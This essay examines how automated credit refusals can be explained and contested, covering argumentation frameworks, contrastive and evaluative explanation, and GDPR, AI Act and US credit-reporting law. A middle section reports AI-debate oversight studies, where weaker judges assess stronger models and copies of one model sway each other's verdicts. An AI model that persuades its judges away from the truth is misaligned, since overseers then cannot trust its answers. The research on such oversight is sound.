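If a bank tells an applicant that its network treats large debts as a sign of recklessness, she can ask how the bank knows. Some theorists think we should judge explanations by how well they survive questions like this. On their view, satisfying the listener isn't enough, because she may later raise an objection the explainer can't answer.

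### Explaining and arguing

In 1992, the psychologists Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar proposed that everyday explanation is often a kind of argument. For example, "the water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the heat to someone who has just touched the water, but it is an argument that the water is hot when said to someone who doubts it. Antaki and Leudar held that people who explain things spend much of their time backing up their claims, so they have to be ready to defend the causes they name.

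Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argumentation, drew a similar distinction in his theory of dialogue. Someone who asks for an explanation accepts that an event happened and wants to understand it, whereas someone who asks for an argument doubts a claim. One conversation can include both requests. The applicant might first ask why the network refused her and then, when told that she owes 30,000, deny it.

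Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others and judge the arguments they hear. This would help explain why we look for reasons that favour our own side, a habit that does more harm when we think alone than when someone else is arguing the opposite. Their evidence includes a logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone, but that most groups solve after discussing it.

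Claims about what reasoning evolved for are hard to test, and people can recognise the puzzle's solution once somebody points it out. If the thesis is right, it also gives us a reason for caution, because people who are good at producing convincing reasons can produce them for choices that had other causes, as the shoppers did with the identical stockings.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

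An explanation of the refusal identifies what produced it, while a justification gives reasons that support the refusal, whether or not those reasons produced it. If the network learned its double penalty from an unrepresentative sample of borrowers, "your debt was 30,000" is a correct explanation but a poor justification. If the bank's staff later discover that most people with the applicant's income and debt default, they have a good justification that played no part in the network's calculation.

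The case for giving people justifications starts with the applicant's lack of say in how the bank built its network. A counterfactual explanation shows her what to change to get a different answer, but if the bank made a mistake, the bank should change something instead. To challenge the mistake, she needs contestability, which requires access to the bank's reasons, a way to answer them, and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

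Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that AI guidelines and data-protection law already call for contestability, but most AI systems aren't designed for it. They want systems that explain themselves in an exchange with people or other machines, and that revise how they make decisions when an objection succeeds. The applicant would still have to object, so this would probably help people with time and confidence the most. It also can't replace checking the network before the bank uses it.

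### Which arguments stand?

Computational argumentation uses software to work out which arguments survive the objections to them. Its best-known model, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), the attacks alone determine which positions are logically consistent. Here is a dispute about the refused applicant:

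- **A:** Refuse the loan, because her debt is 3.
- **B:** She has repaid 2 of the 3, and with a debt of 1 the network scores 3 and approves.
- **C:** She has no document to prove the repayment.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. Let F(S) stand for everything that the set S defends. We start with the empty set, ∅, and apply F until the result stops changing:

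Without C: F(∅) = {B}, F({B}) = {B}  
With C: F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}

An argument that no other argument attacks needs no defence, so even the empty set defends it. Without C, B is accepted and the refusal fails. Adding C defeats B, the only argument that attacks A, so the refusal stands again. If the applicant then finds a bank statement that proves the repayment, this is a fourth argument that attacks C, and the refusal fails again.

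This is the most cautious of several ways Dung defined to decide which arguments stand. Suppose B and C attack each other, because each side says the other's records are wrong. Then none of the three arguments stands. Dung's less cautious definitions allow us to accept either B alone or A and C together, but they don't determine which. The bank would need a separate rule about who has to prove what.

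The calculation does not use the content of the arguments. C defeats B because nobody has attacked C, even if the applicant did repay the money and lost the receipt. A also combines a decision with a claim about its cause. B is a reason to reverse the decision, but whatever she has repaid, the network refused her because the form listed her debt as 3.

### Stronger and weaker arguments

Later frameworks let arguments support one another as well as attack, as *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) describes. Quantitative frameworks also measure how strong each argument is. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, calculates the final strength s of an argument a as

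s(a) = φ(ln(β(a) / (1 − β(a))) + Σ w(b, a)·s(b)), where φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here β(a) is the base score, and the sum covers every argument b that attacks or supports a. The weight w(b, a) is negative for an attack and positive for support. If A, B and C all have a base score of 0.5 and each attack has a weight of −1, we get these results:

| Arguments put forward | Does A stand in Dung's framework? | Strength of B | Strength of A |
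|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | – | 0.50 |
| A and B | No | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A, B and C | Yes | 0.38 | 0.41 |

C only partly restores A, because the weakened B still counts against it. The numbers depend heavily on the weights. If the attacks had a weight of −5, A would fall to 0.08 without C and recover to 0.41 with it. Someone has to choose the weights and base scores and decide how strong A must be for the refusal to stand. The applicant could reasonably contest those choices too.

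### Reading a network as a set of arguments

A unit in a neural network does almost the same calculation, and in some networks it also applies φ to the total. Potyka shows that an MLP of this kind is a quantitative argumentation framework. Each unit is an argument, and its activation is the argument's strength. Positive weights are supports, negative weights are attacks, and the constant that each unit adds corresponds to the argument's base score. An ordinary forward pass therefore computes each argument's strength.

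Potyka also shows that such frameworks have nearly all the properties researchers in the field look for. For example, adding an attacker never strengthens an argument, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out.

The loan network doesn't quite fit, because its ReLU activations can exceed 1, but we can still describe its connections as support and attack. Unit h1 supports approval, and h2 attacks it with twice the weight. Income supports h1, while debt attacks h1 and supports h2. This is a sensible summary of the network, but only because we already know what h1 and h2 measure.

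For a large network, the same reading explains very little. Potyka acknowledges that such networks remain hard to understand because of their size and density. The translation keeps every unit and every weight, so it is as long as the record it translates. It also doesn't specify what each argument claims. A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so nobody could state its "argument" in a sentence, let alone dispute it. The result is also about MLPs, whereas a transformer has attention as well.

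Potyka sees more promise in the reverse approach of building a small framework from data and then training its weights like those of a network. The *Online Handbook* describes a related idea, in which a network learns from examples of accepted and rejected arguments which arguments attack which others.

### Contrasts between arguments

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, use these frameworks to answer "why P rather than Q?" They measure how much an argument influences P and subtract how much it influences Q. In their toy example, a framework classifies a striped, plant-eating animal as a zebra. Eating plants supports "zebra" and "horse" equally, so its influence cancels when we ask why the animal is a zebra rather than a horse, leaving only the stripes as the explanation. They prove that, for a broad class of influence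 measures, subtraction is the only way to combine the two influences that meets a short list of conditions, including that swapping P and Q must reverse the sign of the answer.

They tested the method on a network with 16 hidden units that rates defendants' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Before training it, they deliberately biased the data by raising the risk label of about 70% of the African-American defendants labelled low or medium. They then picked an African-American defendant whom the network rated medium but would have rated low if their race had been Caucasian.

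| Question | Attribution to race | Rank among the eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Why medium? | −0.0175 | Last |
| Why medium rather than low? | 0.2764 | First |

The average rank of race in 141 similar cases improved from 5.16 to 2.62. This is good evidence that an explanation without a foil can hide a bias. It is weaker evidence for argumentation frameworks, because researchers could subtract one output's attributions from another's without calling anything an argument. Yin and colleagues also chose the 141 cases by changing each defendant's race and checking whether the rating changed, a simple test that had already revealed the bias. They haven't yet tested whether the explanations help people.

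### Evidence for and against each option

A contrastive explanation can also be one-sided. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls it persuasive, because it gives reasons for the machine's recommendation and against the alternatives, but never the reverse. He proposes "evaluative AI", which doesn't have to recommend anything. The person chooses which options to consider, and the system gives the evidence for and against each.

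For example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions might narrow seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma would learn that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support this, but its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

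He intends the approach for important decisions that people have time to think about. He admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which applies the idea in a clinical case study, likewise notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly a fact x supports a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence:

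woe(h | x) = log(P(x | h) / P(x | not h))

For example, if 60% of borrowers who defaulted owed more than 10,000, but only 20% of those who repaid did, then owing that much has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, as evidence for default. A negative weight is evidence against the hypothesis.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence about all three price ranges. In the table, a lower Brier score means more accurate and better calibrated answers. Under-reliance is how often people gave a different answer from the model when it was right.

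| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about every option | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

Seeing the evidence about every option improved people's decisions and took no longer. However, the model was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Misleading evidence also remained a problem. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant chose that price.

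In a later test, Benk and Miller (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. A simulated AI that was right 70% of the time provided the help. People were about equally accurate with recommendations, evidence alone or no help. But recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present, and people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. Evidence alone did not significantly change that amount. Decisions took 48.5 seconds with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

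A lower threshold means accepting more themes that aren't there but missing fewer that are. Which error is worse depends on the decision. Accepting less evidence is dangerous when an investigator is deciding whether to accuse someone, but it may not be when a doctor is deciding whether to order a harmless test.

### Does hearing both sides help a judge?

AI safety researchers study debate, a more openly adversarial method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

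*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
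| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the language-model judges more accurate, but making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. Software gave the judges an important safeguard by marking which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story.

Debate helps less reliably when the judge can see all the relevant information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising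 them. Letting the two sides reply to each other produced no measurable further improvement.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even after a debate, people did only modestly better than guessing, which would give 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

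The results for AI judges were mixed. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When three copies of Claude discussed their verdicts, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. Panels that combined different models showed the opposite pattern. Surviving a discussion is therefore weak evidence of truth when the judges are all similar.

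*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges assessing claims about Covid and climate change were steadier with debates than with a single adviser. But the debaters' speaking order affected some verdicts.

### Winning without naming the cause

None of these experiments asked judges to decide what had caused a network's output. An argument could win such a debate without identifying the cause. Suppose the bank defends its refusal by saying that the applicant has a short employment history and that people with short histories default more often. If both statements are true, she may have no answer, and Dung's framework would then accept the argument. It might even be a good justification. But the network has no input for employment, so her history can't have caused the refusal. C has the same problem, since the network has no input for receipts either.

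Defenders of the argumentative standard can reply that the bank should state its causal claim as a separate argument, which others can attack with evidence about the network. For example, someone could defeat the claim "The network refused you because of your employment history" by pointing out that the network has no such input. This reply works, but it means that evidence about the network decides whether the claim stands, and the framework only records which arguments that evidence defeats. The challenger also needs to have the evidence. An applicant who has only the bank's letter can't rerun the network, so a false causal claim may stand because nobody could attack it.

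The debate experiments suggest a partial remedy, which is to have an independent person rerun the network. This is the nearest equivalent to the quotations that judges could trust in the science-fiction debates. But reruns with new inputs can't settle every dispute about the mechanism. For example, objections based on outputs alone couldn't rule out any of the 85 XOR circuits.

Argument can still uncover mistakes that no study of the network would reveal. The network never received information about the applicant's repayment, so even a perfect trace of the refusal would lead back to the debt of 3 on her form without showing that the figure was out of date.

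## What do courts and regulators require of an explanation?

An applicant who suspects that the bank used an out-of-date figure or gave her a false reason can do little unless the law requires the bank to answer her. Her main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in the United States. Neither law mentions neural networks, so courts and regulators have had to work out what a company must tell people when its model is too complex to explain fully.

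### A refused phone contract

In the leading European case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman the courts call CK. It refused because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company can't avoid having to provide this information by calculating scores and leaving the decisions to others. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's highest court in *SCHUFA* (2023) treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

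The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company replied that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. When the City of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

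The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind her score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the law required.

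### Which explanation the court required

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and what result it produced. Some scholars, including Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, had argued that the GDPR contained no such right. Its preamble mentions an explanation, but the article that lists people's rights over automated decisions does not.

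The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used it. The judges based this view on the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. People can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for those decisions.

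For the same purpose, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Erasmus and colleagues may be right that a record of 16 billion operations explains a token, but a bank that sent an applicant such a record as its explanation would break the law.

The CJEU also suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation. In a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The word "could" leaves the decision to national courts, and some may want more, because a counterfactual doesn't obviously describe a procedure or a principle. If national courts accept counterfactuals as sufficient, a bank can meet its duty without knowing what happens inside its network.

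If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case, and the person should not be left with no information.

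### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer reads the network's score and then decides for herself, the decision may not be solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

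Article 86 also requires that the decision have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide them, not the developer, so a bank that buys a network needs to learn enough about it from the seller to explain its decisions. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR covers most fully automated refusals instead.

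Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Austrian Social Ministry's (2025) consumer manual about the right. In July 2026, however, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply on 2 December 2027, no system legally counts as high-risk. When the Commission proposed the delay, it told member states that Article 86 might already apply in the meantime but would have no practical effect (slides reproduced in Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025).

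Some applicants will wait even longer for a right to an explanation, because the amended Act covers systems that were on the market before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps using an older network without significant changes therefore seems to owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, though its obligations under the GDPR are unaffected.

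### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for an adverse credit decision, whether a person or a program made it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a statement of reasons, which under Regulation B, its implementing rule, "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (WBK, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*). A lender can't satisfy the regulation by saying only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

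The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, says in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In practice, this means that a lender shouldn't use a model to refuse people if it can't find out why the model refused them.

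Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender with an opaque model can't simply tick whichever reason seems closest on Regulation B's sample forms, which list common reasons for a refusal. The reasons it gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as the CFPB (2024) put it when it published the circular in the Federal Register.

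In May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) among them in its online library. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawals are not necessarily final. According to NCLC's summary of *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not dispute the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its notice.

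Lenders still have the duty after the withdrawal, but it is harder for them to predict how strictly the CFPB will enforce it. The circulars were only the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA and Regulation B, which both remain in force. A lender that argued its model was too complex to explain would still have to find support for that exception in the law.

### What could the bank write?

The refused applicant has an income of 40,000 and debts of 30,000. Here is how four short letters would probably fare, assuming that the network alone made the decision:

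| Letter | GDPR | ECOA and Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "Your employment history is too short" | Fails, because the network didn't use it | Fails for the same reason |
| The network's three equations | Probably fails, because most applicants couldn't follow them | Probably fails, because they don't single out a principal reason |
| "Your score was below our minimum" | Fails, because it doesn't say which data the bank used | Fails, because a failed score isn't a specific reason |
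| "Your debts are too high" | Probably fails, because it leaves out the income and how the network used both figures | Probably passes |

A letter like this one would plausibly satisfy the GDPR:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision using two figures from your form, your yearly income (€40,000) and your debts (€30,000). The program gives one point for every €10,000 by which your income exceeds your debts, and takes away two points for every €10,000 of debt above the first €10,000. You gained 1 point and lost 4, so your score was −3. We lend to people who score 2 or more. You would have got the loan with the same income and debts of €13,300 or less, or with the same debts and an income of €90,000 or more. If either figure is wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can tell us, and a member of staff who can change the decision will look at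 your case again.

An American letter can be much shorter:

> We have denied your application for credit. Our principal reasons are:
>
> 1. You have too much debt. You owe $30,000, and our scoring system deducts points for debts above $10,000.
> 2. Your income of $40,000 is too low for debts of this size.

The bank would also have to include standard wording, such as a notice that the law forbids discrimination in lending. It wouldn't have to offer a review by a person or say what would have changed the decision.

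The American letter gives two reasons because either her debt or her income could count as the principal one, depending on which approved applicants the bank compares her with. The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare a refused applicant either with people who only just qualified or with all applicants, and accepts other methods that give similar results.

If the bank used a large network, it could not write the second paragraph of the European letter, because nobody could state the whole rule in three sentences. It could still write the rest, since it could find the counterfactuals by rerunning the network. The American letter might be harder to get right, because the bank would probably rank the reasons with an attribution method, and these methods often disagree.

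### Do such letters help people understand?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law relies on individuals to protect themselves with information that most lack the time or expertise to use. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, welcomes Article 86 but expects it to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR.

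Defenders of these duties claim that they have practical benefits, not that they give people full understanding. In another manual, for businesses, the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The CFPB gave reasons that apply even if an applicant never contests the decision. It said that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to state their reasons, and that applicants can learn how to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

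Whether a short letter is enough depends on what is wrong with the decision. If the applicant has already repaid $20,000, she can spot the mistake from the words "you owe $30,000" alone. If the double penalty for debt is unjustified, even the longer European letter helps her little, because it states the penalty without giving any evidence that people with large debts default more often. She could only guess that the penalty was wrong. Edwards and Veale's criticism therefore seems right about unfair rules, which an auditor with access to the bank's records could find much more easily, but less persuasive about wrong data.

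### Who checks that the reasons are true?

Both regimes require true reasons, but an applicant usually cannot tell when a plausible reason is false. CK's case was unusual because the information she received included a score that made her credit look very good, although the operator had refused her for poor credit.

The Vienna court asked whether an explanation has to be detailed enough for the person to check that the decision was based on it. It observed that without such a check, any company could give false information. The CJEU held that the company must describe what it actually did, and that if CK's real score differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. She can also check her own data through a separate right of access. But the CJEU didn't say that the company must give her the means to test the explanation herself.

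The expert's list of other scores could be used for such a test. Suppose the bank claimed that it gave income and debt equal weight, so that the score was income minus debt. An approved applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 has a score of 3, which fits the claim. Another applicant, with an income of 9 and a debt of 3, should then have a score of 6, but the network gave him 2. These two rows would disprove the bank's claim, but they would also reveal two strangers' finances, so the Vienna court asked whether an authority or a court could do the checking instead.

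The judges ruled that protected trade secrets and third-party data must go to an authority or a court, which makes it possible to check the bank's explanation. The GDPR also empowers data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority with access to the network could rerun the refused application with a debt of 13,300 and see whether the answer changed, which would be a better test than comparing past scores. This works only if the bank has kept the exact version of the network that made the decision. The rerun could confirm the counterfactual, but not the bank's account of the mechanism.

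An examiner also has to look for what a letter leaves out. If a letter gave only the income the applicant needed and omitted the penalty for debt, rerunning the model with that income would still confirm the letter. Under the GDPR, the omission would probably breach the bank's duty to say which data it used, but the examiner would discover the omission only by changing the debt as well.

Such checks can also be slow. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour. Her case then went back to Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law but doesn't decide the dispute.
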